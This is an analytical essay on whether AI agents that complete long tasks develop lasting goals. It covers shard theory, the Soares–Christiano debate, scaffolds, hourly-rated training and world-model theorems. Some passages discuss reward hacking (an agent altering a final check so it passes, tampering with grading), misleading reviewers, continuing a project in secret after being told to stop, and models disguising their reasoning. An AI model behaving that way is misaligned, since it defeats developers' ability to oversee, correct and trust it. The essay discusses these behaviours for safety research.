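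Reward is the obvious candidate for a goal that would apply in every task. As developers train agents on more kinds of task, fewer substitutes for reward will match it perfectly. Critics of shard theory therefore expect training to select against agents that pursue the substitutes and favour those that pursue reward itself. The CoinRun results show a substitute losing influence on a small scale, since moving the coin in a small share of training levels was enough to make "go right" much less dominant.

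Turner replies that agents learn only from what they do in training. He imagines a glitch in the strategy game StarCraft that gives a million points of reward for 300 precise actions in a row. Even with only ten possible actions per step, an agent choosing at random would find the sequence once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts, so training would never reinforce using the glitch, however large the reward. This shows that agents can miss enormous rewards, but not that they aren't trying to get reward, because an agent whose only goal was reward might also fail to discover the glitch.

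Turner estimated a roughly 2–5% chance that agents end up making decisions mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they care about reward at least somewhat. The second estimate is compatible with shard theory, since reward could be one of the things an agent made up of many shards cares about.

### The missing middle

A common criticism is that shard theory describes the beginning and end of an agent's development but little of what comes between. An agent trained to collect diamonds starts with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and eventually has shards with something like beliefs and desires, which negotiate with one another. One critic asked what happens in the middle, and whether the theory had only moved the problem of explaining agents into the agent's head. If each shard is itself an agent with a goal, it is fair to ask how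 that goal formed and why it is unified.

Turner agreed that the gap was substantial but thought it was smaller than the critic suggested. He pointed to the juice story, in which rules start to use predictions and then a planner. He also said that advanced shards aren't quite rational agents, but that he was confused about in what ways they are agentic. The juice story explains how a reflex could come to depend on a world model, but not how the baby's brain chooses between the juice and the adult when both shards are active, which is the step that matters most for unification.

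This gap makes the theory hard to test. Pope and Turner don't specify how the planner works, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine. They leave the weights and preferences in the formula above open, so anyone who chooses them after seeing an agent's behaviour can make the formula fit almost any behaviour.

Pope and Turner tried to show that the theory rules some things out. They invented the claim that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers, and argued that no history of rewards would produce such a shard. A reader replied that one could invent such a history, perhaps starting from a link between sunflowers and nature. Pope and Turner also attributed the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it) partly to the influence of shards, but they reported that an experiment with pigeons seemed to contradict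 this explanation.

AI should allow better tests, because developers can record every reward an agent receives. But even a complete record for CoinRun would not show whether training strengthened a computation about the coin or one about going right. To predict that, the theory would need an account of which computations an agent has available at each stage of training.

Some shard theorists have also claimed that developers could reliably shape an agent's final values through the order and size of its rewards. Critics doubt this because small networks can differ even after identical training. Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do modular addition, the addition used on a clock face. It does this by combining waves of different frequencies. Across five networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, one used five main frequencies,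 three used four, and one used three. This suggests that the training schedule may not determine everything an agent learns, though it isn't evidence about values, since all five networks learned the same task.

Researchers could instead look for shards inside the network. If a shard is a fairly separate part that promotes one kind of behaviour, they should be able to disable it and leave the other shards mostly intact. The alternative is one large, tangled circuit, in which every reward slightly changes the whole circuit. Early evidence from other networks was mixed. The parts of Inception V1, an image-recognition network, depend heavily on one another, while researchers have found more separable circuits in language models. Neither kind of network was trained through reinforcement learning, so the maze-solving agent with several context-dependent goals is a more relevant case.

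Researchers could also test the two views by giving an agent the same options twice, with the same predicted outcomes, but changing a detail of the setting so that it resembles a different part of the agent's training. An agent with a unified objective should make the same choice both times, while one with context-dependent shards may not. But shard theorists also expect broad, planning-capable shards to take over eventually, so they could explain a consistent result by saying that the takeover had already happened. To make a testable prediction, they would have to say how much training the takeover requires.

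### Turner's forecast

In 2023, replying to *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Turner asked Soares for predictions that would distinguish Soares's view from others, and offered some of his own. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI systems would be able to write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with a randomly chosen novel from a typical American bookstore. He gave an 85% chance that, if this happened, systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. He also predicted that people close to Soares's institute would offer a new defence of their views on that date, and that a range of people still wouldn't change their minds.

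Together, the two main figures imply about a 60% chance that tool-like systems would succeed and a 10% chance that only less tool-like systems would. The remaining 30% is the chance that every system would fail. That result would tell us little, because Soares expects AI that doesn't want things to be bad at long tasks.

The date has passed, but nobody seems to have published a score for the forecast, and its terms are loose enough that people could argue at length about whether it came true. Turner would accept blinded human raters, or language models that agree with human raters at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. He didn't say whether the raters must read whole books, how much a person may edit the text, or whether a system may write a hundred novels and submit the best one. A random bookstore novel is also an easier standard to meet than Soares's example of a long series full of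 foreshadowing.

"Tool-like" is even harder to score. Turner said he didn't know how to define it in a way Soares would accept, and other commenters objected that the definition was most of the disagreement. He suggested that people could judge the clear cases and leave the rest unresolved, perhaps by polling AI researchers on how much a system seemed to want things. One commenter proposed that a tool, such as a calculator, has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. But a calculator can be part of a larger machine that does have such preferences. If software repeatedly prompts a language model to outline, draft and revise a novel, whether judges call it tool-like may depend on whether they consider the model alone or the whole system.

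Writing a novel is also a doubtful test of Soares's argument, which is about surprises. Few outside events interrupt a novelist's plot, whereas an engineering project can be disrupted by late suppliers, new regulations and broken parts. Turner's prediction was also about doing long tasks without "general, cross-situational goal-directedness", while Soares's argument requires only that the system keep returning to its target within the task. A system that repaired its plot after every bad chapter, then started an unrelated book for the next customer, would fit both views.

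## The case that planning skill can grow without lasting goals

Soares and the shard theorists both look for an agent's targets inside the agent. A third group points out that users can also supply a target each time they use the system. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback, raised this objection in the comments on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research agreed with him, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sided with Soares.

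### A planner that accepts any target

Suppose a theatre asks an AI system which action would sell the most tickets next season, and the system gives a good answer. Christiano doubts that this shows the system wants to sell tickets. The theatre might next ask which action would cut its heating bill the most. If the system answers equally well, it has a general skill at working out what actions lead to, and it can apply that skill to whatever target it receives. In symbols,

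best action = argmaxₐ E[target | situation, a],

which means the action a that leads to the highest expected amount of the target. The skill lies in predicting the outcomes and finding the maximum. The target is an input, just as the situation is, so training could improve the skill enormously without storing any particular target. Such a system is retargetable. A system with a lasting goal of selling tickets might instead slant its advice about heating, for instance by recommending a plan that frees up money for advertising when a better one exists.

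Soares's supporters cited his argument that a complete plan for a surprising world would be too big to write in advance. Christiano replied that people could ask again whenever something changed, and he saw no important difference between asking once and asking many times. For example, if the lead actor breaks a leg, the theatre can repeat its question about tickets.

Soares anticipated this reply in an older comment, which another participant quoted. He describes what an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, could do when people ask it for a plan in a world too chaotic to plan for. It could fail to find a plan, or run out of memory and time. It could return a plan that involves running some other reasoner as events unfold, which people would then have to make safe. Or it could ask for fresh observations and return one action at a time, for reasons people may not understand. The last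 of these is Christiano's proposal, and Soares thinks calling such a system an "oracle" only makes it sound safer than it is.

People who carry out every action a system recommends have more or less handed it control, so they have good reason to check it carefully. But the system may still have no goal of its own, because each action could follow from the target in the latest question. People may not even need to ask it very often. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes an experiment in which agents used software tools to work with data. Agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned anew before every action, and they generated a third to a half as much text.

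Christiano also asked for an example of a task that AI won't be able to do until it wants things. He suspected that the answer would be something like going to the moon, and that people would still be making Soares's argument after AI had made research ten times faster. He thought Soares's example of foreshadowing was weak, because a writer can decide what will happen, make a note of it and put hints in earlier chapters. In response, a participant quoted Soares's earlier prediction that a model trained only on data up to 1990 wouldn't come up with certain later ideas about what superintelligent machines should do. That would test original thinking, but a model could pass the test without keeping any goal from one question to the next.

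### Two meanings of "want"

Christiano mainly objects that Soares switches between two senses of "want" in his argument. The weak sense is Soares's behavioural one, and Christiano pointed out that language models in 2023 already met it. When someone asked a model how to achieve X, it proposed a method, and when the method failed it proposed another. An AI that wants something in the strong sense has goals that people can't set by changing the prompt and may not discover by testing. Arguments that AI is dangerous usually depend on the strong sense.

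The argument he objects to has two steps:

1. A system that completes a long task wants to complete it.
2. A system that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures that get in its way.

Soares's definition makes the first step true in the weak sense, but the second is plausible only in the strong sense. An AI that pursues X because the prompt tells it to will pursue Y when the prompt changes, so the two steps don't combine into a case for danger.

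Kokotajlo replied that controllable wants are still wants. He agreed that an AI that wanted whatever its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but pointed out that the title of Soares's essay refers only to wanting, not to hidden and uncontrollable wanting. He suggested that people could first agree that success at long tasks goes with wanting, then argue about whether future wants will be transparent and easy to control. He also thinks wanting comes in degrees, and that a suitable prompt, training on human feedback and a scaffold all increase it in a language model.

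Christiano answered that it would then be better to show people language-model agents achieving goals, and to warn them that such agents would become more common and competent, and more frightening if their goals conflicted with ours. Kokotajlo said this was almost exactly the pitch he already gave. They agreed about most of the facts and disagreed mainly about how much Soares had claimed.

Kokotajlo's reply fairly defends Soares's definition, but it gives up the link to a unified objective, since an agent's wants could change with every prompt. Kokotajlo accepted that language models didn't seem to have preferences that stayed coherent over time unless a prompt or scaffold was meant to give them some.

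### Persistence from the scaffold

Greenblatt argues that software outside the model can keep an agent working towards its goal. Suppose a scaffold uses a language model to organise a conference. The scaffold stores the goal in a file. It sends the model that goal, some notes on progress and the latest news, such as a cancellation by the venue, and prompts it for the next action. Then it carries out the action, adds the result to the notes and repeats the process. The model only answers short questions. The system returns to its goal after every setback because a line of code puts the goal into every prompt.

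Greenblatt compared the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long-term result and keeps assigning new tasks. He thought corporations often achieve long-term goals in roughly this way. He gave two reasons why the agents of 2023 were unlikely to have hidden goals. First, people had designed the prompts and scaffolds and understood why they worked. Second, people could read an agent's intermediate goals in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Kokotajlo thought the second reason was the important one, and was researching what happens when models learn to disguise their reasoning. Greenblatt replied that the first reason would count against Soares's view even if nobody could read the reasoning.

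A goal stored as text is easy to change but also easy to lose. On a long task, the scaffold has to shorten its notes when they outgrow what the model can read at once. Chen and colleagues describe research in which this shortening silently removed safety rules from an agent's instructions. A rule that hasn't come up yet looks irrelevant, so the summary leaves it out. The agent can then break the rule even though nothing inside the model has changed.

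One commenter tried to make the opposing case by treating the model and scaffold as a single system. Developers get better results when they let the system handle more obstacles on its own, so they might keep doing so until it was dangerously good at pursuing goals, even if they never trained a network that had goals. The commenter doubted this would happen. If it did, it would be a serious safety problem, but the lasting goal would be in software that people had written, and training wouldn't have produced it.

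Greenblatt conceded that his argument would fail if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's power came from that, rather than from imitating people or from processes people designed. When a programmer writes the loop, people know why the agent returns to its goal. But reinforcement learning rewards any internal process that leads to success, including one that steers towards something slightly different from what the prompt asked for. Another commenter predicted that developers would find the extra power from reinforcement learning too tempting to give up.

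Companies now train agents heavily with reinforcement learning, so the concession matters more than it did in 2023. But developers can also reward agents for doing whatever each prompt asks, so this training doesn't necessarily give them lasting goals. It can, however, make them worse at following instructions, which makes them harder to retarget. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning on search tasks had this effect on a model, though they caution that the effect depends heavily on the reward and the environment.

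### Rating every hour of a six-month project

The choice of what to reward in training also matters. Greenblatt imagines training an AI on projects that last six months. A person reviews each hour of its work and rates how good its actions seem for the long-term objective. At 40 hours a week, that gives 1,040 ratings per project, compared with one for rewarding only the final result.

The two kinds of training can favour different behaviour. Suppose the project is a new payroll system, and success means passing an automatic check at the end. In hour 300 the agent has three options, with invented numbers:

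| Action | Rating out of 10 | Chance of passing the final check |
|---|---|---|
| Add a feature the client asked for | 8 | 60% |
| Rewrite old code whose faults only the agent has noticed | 4 | 75% |
| Alter the final check so that it always passes | 0 | 100% |

Training on hourly ratings favours the new feature, which looks most useful to the reviewer. Training on the final result favours altering the check, if the agent sometimes tries it. Neither favours rewriting the old code, which would improve the payroll system most. Hourly ratings prevent the worst outcome, altering the check, because the reviewer recognises it as tampering. If the agent could pass it off as a routine repair and get a 9, hourly ratings would favour it too.

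Greenblatt concludes that an AI trained this way is much less likely to want the long-term outcome, and more likely to "want" to take actions the reviewer will think lead to good outcomes, or to pursue some other substitute. The approach works best if training credits each hour only with its own rating, as MONA does. If training also credits each hour with all the later ratings, the agent can gain by misleading the reviewer early so that its later work looks better.

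The method could make the agent less capable, since reviewers will mark down good ideas they don't understand. Greenblatt considers it an open question whether the loss would be large. Rewarding final results instead requires a whole project for each score, which he thinks is very expensive even for tasks of about two hours.

Ratings also take a lot of human labor. Chen and colleagues report that one well-known project used 800,000 human labels to train a model that scores individual steps in mathematical reasoning. Hourly ratings of about 770 six-month projects would require the same number of labels, and an hour of work takes much longer to review than a line of algebra. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to automate the scoring. Unless something else checks them, however, automated scores tend to favor steps that look plausible over steps that are correct, so an agent trained on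 them might learn to appear productive without making progress.

### Learning to want reward

Christiano does expect some AI systems to develop lasting goals, but for a different reason from Soares. He thinks a system that gets high reward in many different contexts is particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that reliably goes with it, such as the grader's approval. It might also want something else that gave it a reason to seek reward throughout training. For example, a system that wanted influence after training might try to score well on every task so that its developers would release it.

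Christiano thinks this tendency grows as models become more competent in general, and has little to do with the length of their tasks. Suppose one system were trained on thousands of one-minute questions about law, chemistry and cookery, and another only on year-long building projects. Soares's argument gives more reason to expect the second to behave as if it wants things, while Christiano's gives more reason to worry about the first, because its tasks have almost nothing in common except that something marks the answers. Christiano also thinks every new language model provides evidence about this, so nobody has to wait until AI can do very long tasks.

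One participant thought Christiano was defending a stronger version of Soares's position. In one respect he was, since a system that wanted reward in every context would have something close to a unified objective. Such a system would be hard to detect because it would look retargetable. It would help sell tickets when the prompt asked for that, and help cut the heating bill when the prompt changed, because each would earn it reward. It would behave differently from a system with no lasting goal only when it could get more reward by ignoring the request, for instance by tampering with the grading. Good answers on both tasks show that planning skill is general, but they can't rule out a lasting desire for reward, which is the goal that worries Christiano most.

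Soares's and Christiano's views are hard to test against each other because new models usually become more capable, train on more kinds of tasks and handle longer tasks all at once. A better test would train two groups of models on the same variety of tasks to the same level of general ability, but give one group much longer tasks. If length itself matters, the models in that group should return to their own targets more often after the prompt changes.

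### Motives that outweigh a goal

In his review of Soares's essay, Byrnes accepts the link between long tasks and wanting. He thinks the same fact may disappoint an investor, who sees that AI can't found and run a company, and relieve someone worried about safety, who sees that AI doesn't pursue long-term goals. But he doesn't think the link makes disaster inevitable, because an agent with a long-term goal can also have other motives that outweigh it.

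For example, suppose an agent scores each plan by adding up how strongly its motives favour or oppose it. Halfway through a project, the agent's developers tell it to stop. Its desire to finish adds 6 to the score of a plan to carry on in secret, but its desire to be honest subtracts 9, so the plan scores −3. If stopping scores zero, the agent stops. It may still keep finding ways around late deliveries and broken software, because its desire to be honest doesn't lower the scores of those plans.

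The other motives, such as honesty, have to prevail reliably when motives conflict. If an agent acted honestly in 99.9% of conflicts, and each conflict were independent, it would still have a 63% chance of acting dishonestly at least once in 1,000 conflicts. An agent that is good at getting round obstacles may also find dishonest plans that don't trigger its motive to be honest.

Byrnes's point is mainly about safety and doesn't settle whether the agent has a unified objective. That depends on whether the agent weighs finishing a task against honesty the same way in every situation.

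Byrnes mentions two other options. Developers could design the goal so that betrayal doesn't look attractive in new situations, perhaps with training like Greenblatt's hourly ratings, though Byrnes is sceptical that this would be practical. Or they could keep people involved and avoid building agents that pursue long-term goals on their own.

### How much of the ability is in the model

Greenblatt's argument about scaffolds is more convincing if scaffolds supply much of the ability to complete long tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can complete, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. But more elaborate scaffolds don't always help, because dividing a task into more pieces can give the model guidance that doesn't suit a particular step. Chen and colleagues consider how much of the ability comes from the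 model and how much from the scaffold to be the most consequential open measurement problem in the field. They say that none of the papers they surveyed includes a controlled comparison that would settle it.

Other work from 2026 compares scaffolds directly, with conflicting results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which calls scaffolds "harnesses", cites results in which switching to a more general scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. On another set of programming tasks, six leading models in the same scaffold scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other.

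*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) provides evidence for the opposite view. It tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds only 0.3%. The figure for models is low partly because the three models were fairly similar. The scaffold had more effect on the amount of text used than on success, and one model used twice as much text per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

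These results can be reconciled if an unsuitable scaffold can greatly lower a good model's score while several suitable ones give similar scores. The choice of scaffold may also matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. The comparison is rough because the second range mixes two models and covers fewer scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold could change a model's result by up to four tasks out of 15, but some of that difference could be chance because the model attempted each task only once.

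*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models in three scaffolds on longer AI research tasks. Across scaffolds, the models' best scores from three attempts changed by at most 0.035, and their ranking stayed the same. Their average scores changed by up to 0.055, so the scaffold mainly affected how consistently a model did well.

All of these scaffolds keep prompting the model to continue, so the comparisons can't show how it would do without that help. They do suggest that strong models need little elaborate planning software written by people, and that today's agents don't owe most of their persistence to it. One scaffold in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gave the model a single tool for typing commands, while the other two added special tools for reading, searching and editing files, and the choice made almost no difference to success.

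That experiment doesn't count against Christiano's objection, because each model received 642 different targets, one per task, and used the same skills on all of them. A model could supply nearly all of the planning and persistence and still get its target from the prompt. To find a lasting goal, researchers would have to change the target many times and look for something the model kept pursuing anyway.

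## What success on long tasks requires an agent to have learned

An agent that can pursue whatever goal it is given has presumably learned a lot about the effects of its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. If an agent reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, someone can work out how its environment behaves from its choices alone. The agent must therefore contain that information, whatever its design or training.

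*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) recounts Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues, whose own theorem is about predictions, object that the older theorem shows only that a regulator must respond to each state in a fixed way. The response could be the same in every state, so a valve that always stayed open could count as a model.

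### The bound

In the paper, a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. For a robot in an office building, one state might be "standing outside the lift", an action "press the call button", and a possible next state "the doors are open". For any state s, action a and next state s′, P is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to s′, and P̂ is the estimate of P.

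The robot receives a goal and chooses each action based on that goal and everything that has happened so far. A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charging point. The number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. A goal can also include alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer, where achieving either is enough.

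The theorem allows for failures. The failure rate δ, a number between 0 and 1, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time. Suppose an agent meets this standard for every goal of depth n or less, where n is greater than 1. Its choices then determine estimates that satisfy

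|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If the call button opens the doors half the time, P is 0.5 and the bound works out as follows.

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

An estimate with an error of 0.35 is nearly useless, since it could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85. The bound becomes much tighter as the goals get deeper. An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one on goals of depth 501 must know as much as a perfect agent limited to depth 51.

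The bound is weak for rare events. If the button has a 1% chance of trapping the robot in the lift, a perfect agent at depth 51 could be off by up to 2 percentage points, twice the true probability, so it may treat the event as impossible. To guarantee an estimate within a tenth of the true value, the agent would have to handle goals almost 20,000 sub-goals deep. Soares's argument is about obstacles that nobody listed beforehand, and an agent can have a world model that satisfies the bound while knowing little about many of them.

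### How an agent's choices reveal what it knows

The proof uses a series of either-or goals. Suppose the button works 80% of the time, and a researcher wants to discover this from the robot's behaviour alone. She gives the robot a goal that it achieves either by turning left and then having the doors open at most k times in ten presses, or by turning right and then having them open more than k times in ten presses. The robot may take as long as it likes to get back to the button after each press. The turn doesn't affect the lift, and only shows which alternative the robot has chosen.

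The researcher starts with k at 0 and raises it by one each time. When k is 7, a perfect robot turns right, because the doors have a 68% chance of opening more than seven times. When k is 8, it turns left, because the doors have a 62% chance of opening at most eight times. The robot switches at eight out of ten, so she estimates the probability as 0.8. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 8 or 9, so she might estimate 0.9 instead. She can then repeat the procedure for every other state, action and outcome.

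A goal with ten presses has depth 21, because each press involves two sub-goals (pressing the button and getting the right result) and the first turn adds one more. More presses determine the switching point more precisely, so deeper goals give a tighter bound.

These goals are strange because each one is a bet on a probability, and the robot needs its knowledge only to choose a side. A programming agent could complete months of work without having to decide whether a test will fail more than 12 times in 25 runs. If it can't make such decisions, it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, however long its projects are. Richens and colleagues note that a small set of these goals is enough for the proof, and they think many other sets of tasks would probably work too, but they don't show that ordinary work such as debugging would.

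### Agents that don't need a world model

Richens and colleagues also prove that when goals must be met immediately after the first action, an agent can choose optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. If every button in a building has the same chance of bringing the lift, the robot can press any of them and do as well as possible, whether that chance is 1% or 99%. If the buttons differ, it has to know which one is most likely to produce each outcome, but not what that likelihood is.

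This result concerns goals with a short horizon and does not cover short-sighted training methods such as MONA. An agent trained with MONA still works through long tasks, though it may need less knowledge of its own because the overseer supplies much of the foresight.

A long task isn't sufficient for the theorem either, because the agent must also handle many different goals. The theorem doesn't cover the CoinRun agent, which receives no instructions and always does much the same thing, and making its levels longer wouldn't change that. Richens and colleagues compare their result with inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. Just as researchers need to see an agent pursue several goals to recover its environment fully, they need to see it act in several environments to recover its goal fully. CoinRun's training levels always had the coin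 at the end, so researchers couldn't tell from the agent's behaviour in them whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

### Assumptions and tests

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can see the whole state. The agent's choices must not be random. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent mistakes, such as a robot falling downstairs and breaking. Long real-world projects violate most of these conditions.

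*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of them. Agents may choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. At one half, a robot could meet the standard by tossing a coin to decide between left and right, since it would choose the better option half the time, and the researcher would learn nothing from its choices. Below one half, the researcher can still recover the probabilities, but less accurately. For a probability of 0.5, a goal depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.4, the error could be as large as 0.28, compared with 0.13 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, simpler bets are enough, such as whether the doors will open three times in a row or stay shut ten times in a row.

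The theorem also holds if the agent can't see the whole state, because the goals have no deadline. After its first choice, the robot can wander at random and will still get back to the button eventually, and it can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if speed mattered, and that it does fail if the goals concern what the agent sees rather than the true state. In a building where every room looked the same, for example, an agent could achieve goals of that kind perfectly without knowing anything about the layout.

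Another assumption is that the agent meets its standard on every goal, which real agents rarely do. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a similar bound for agents that do well only on average over a set of test goals, and that bound also tightens as the goals get deeper.

The assumption that the environment never changes matters most because the dispute is about unfamiliar tasks. A robot may know that an alarm and a warning light always come on together without knowing whether one causes the other. That is enough to pursue new goals in the same building, but not after an electrician cuts the wire between them. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that copes with enough such changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an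 old one.

The researchers also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. However, the researchers had built a world model into each agent and made it plan with that model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing world model, but not that ordinary training produces one.

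*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides better evidence on that point. Its agent controls a simulated arm with two joints and gets a reward when the fingertip comes within a set distance of a target. Training was model-free, meaning the agent was neither given a world model nor explicitly trained to learn one, and used only four targets. The researchers still recovered an accurate model of how the arm moves. Larger networks earned more reward and contained more accurate models, and new policies trained inside those models did better on targets the agent had never seen. The link between reward and model accuracy is a correlation, and a larger network might improve each independently.

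An agent that fails on long tasks may still have a world model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent falls well short on a set of goals, one can always construct an inaccurate world model in which the same behaviour would be competent. So it is hard to tell from failures alone whether an agent has false beliefs, plans badly or has no beliefs at all.

### Having a model and using it

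The theorem applies to any agent whose choices are good enough, even one that never predicts anything. Such an agent could look up its actions in a table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. The researcher at the lift could look up her either-or goals in this table and recover the same probabilities. The table would be far too big to store for the projects Soares has in mind, but the theorem also applies to compact rules that make equally good choices. A sufficiently good bundle of heuristics therefore contains a world model too.

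Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent has a world model, but not that it uses the model for planning. The conference version of their paper was titled *General agents need world models* (2025), but "contain" is more accurate than "need". Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether an agent plans with its model, and they have found signs of planning in a few networks.

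The agent in the theorem also receives its goal as an input, and it must do well on any goal it is given. This agent is Christiano's retargetable planner. An agent that pursued one fixed objective and ignored its instructions would fail on most goals, so the theorem wouldn't cover it. But the theorem could cover an agent that followed instructions only to earn reward, because that agent would turn left and right at the same values of k as one with no lasting goal.

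### Choosing one step at a time

Even if an agent can have a world model without planning, long tasks may be difficult enough to require planning. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) compares agents that look ahead with agents that score each available action and take the highest-scoring one.

Suppose an agent chooses whichever option its scoring rule rates higher. The rule gives option A a score of 8 and option B a score of 3, so the agent chooses A. But A leads to no reward, while B leads to a reward of 100. Raising that reward to a million doesn't change the agent's choice, so its loss has no upper limit. Wang and colleagues prove that an environment like this exists for any scoring rule that prefers one action to another, and for any task of at least two steps.

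Considering more options at once doesn't solve the problem. Beam search, for example, keeps the few partial plans with the highest total scores and discards the rest. If it keeps five, five dead ends that each score 8 are enough to push out option B at the first step. An agent that simulates each action and sees the resulting reward will choose B instead, and in some environments looking one step ahead raises the agent's reward from nothing to the maximum. But lookahead has a similar weakness, since an agent that simulates three steps won't see a reward that comes ten steps later.

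In the proof, the scores can be unrelated to the long-term result. An agent that had learned to give option B a score of 100 would choose it without simulating anything. Temporal-difference learning produces scores of this kind. The proof establishes that an agent needs some information about later consequences when it chooses. It can calculate that information on the spot or have it stored from training.

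Wang and colleagues recognise that reinforcement learning can store the results of planning in a model's parameters, but object that the model then can't revise its early commitments during a task. That objection seems too strong. An agent that chooses its action anew in each state can change course whenever its stored scores are higher for a different action. It can choose badly when it reaches a state for which those scores are wrong.

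The paper also includes an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. The model answered questions by following links through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Each question came with a part of the network that contained a correct path, and only the method of choosing links varied. As the paths got longer, accuracy fell quickly with step-by-step choice, only slightly less quickly with beam search, and more slowly with lookahead.

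Most of the performance loss came from the first step, where step-by-step choice and beam search often took links that scored well but led nowhere useful. All three methods, including lookahead, did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all three failed when they forced a bad one. Lookahead often recovered from its own errors, so the forced bad steps may have been unusually hard to undo.

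The researchers then added a planner called FLARE, which simulates possible continuations, uses the results to rate the next action, takes that action and plans again. With FLARE, the small model often did better than the much larger GPT-4o reasoning step by step. This shows that lookahead can help a lot when a model's local judgements are poor. It is weaker evidence about current frontier models, which have had far more training on long tasks and may have learned to rate actions better. People wrote FLARE's search procedure, so the experiment doesn't show that training would create one.

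### Training models to combine skills

To find out what training creates, researchers need to control everything a model learns from. Men, Jin and colleagues did this in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026), using artificial crafting tasks in three domains: fantasy alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly. In each domain, the model has to make a requested item from simpler ones. An item may have several recipes, and each recipe needs all of its ingredients. For example, a potion might require either powdered root and spring water, or dried moss and salt. If every recipe takes two ingredients and no ingredient can be reused, an item four levels above the raw materials takes 15 steps. The researchers could therefore set the length of a task exactly. They also kept some combinations of items out of the training data to use in tests.

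Models that first wrote out how each action would change the situation did better on long tasks than models that learned to output the next action directly. This is evidence that a world model helps when an agent uses it, which the theorem leaves open. But the researchers had trained the better models to write out their predictions, so the result doesn't show that a model would start doing so without being shown how.

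Models that had learned only short tasks struggled to combine them into long ones, although the long tasks consisted entirely of steps they had learned. Adding a small amount of long-task data improved their planning substantially. This complicates the argument that heuristics can scale by combining in new ways, because the ability to combine them seems to need its own training, though not much. But a model that has learned to chain familiar steps may still be following rules rather than searching.

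Including inefficient solutions in the training data severely damaged performance on long tasks, because small errors accumulated over many steps. The researchers then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has a model try the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score better than the others. GRPO helped only within a certain range of task lengths and data quality, and was either unnecessary or ineffective outside it. A score given at the end of a long task reinforces bad steps along with good ones. In these experiments, reinforcement learning on long tasks built on planning ability from earlier training and could not reliably supply that ability when it was missing.

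Men and colleagues also trained single models to imitate several teachers from different domains. When the teachers planned in compatible ways, what the model learned carried over to environments it hadn't trained on. When their ways of planning conflicted completely, learning from one teacher made the model forget what it had learned from another. So training on many domains can favour a shared way of planning. Each task still had a different target item, which the model received as an input.

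### When planning is worth its cost

Lookahead takes time and computation, while a stored response takes almost none once the agent has learned it. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained agents to choose between the two. Their agent has a planner that finds good actions in any situation, and a fast policy that reacts well only in situations like those it trained on. Each action takes one unit of time, and making a plan that covers k steps takes an additional αk units, where α is the time needed to plan one step.

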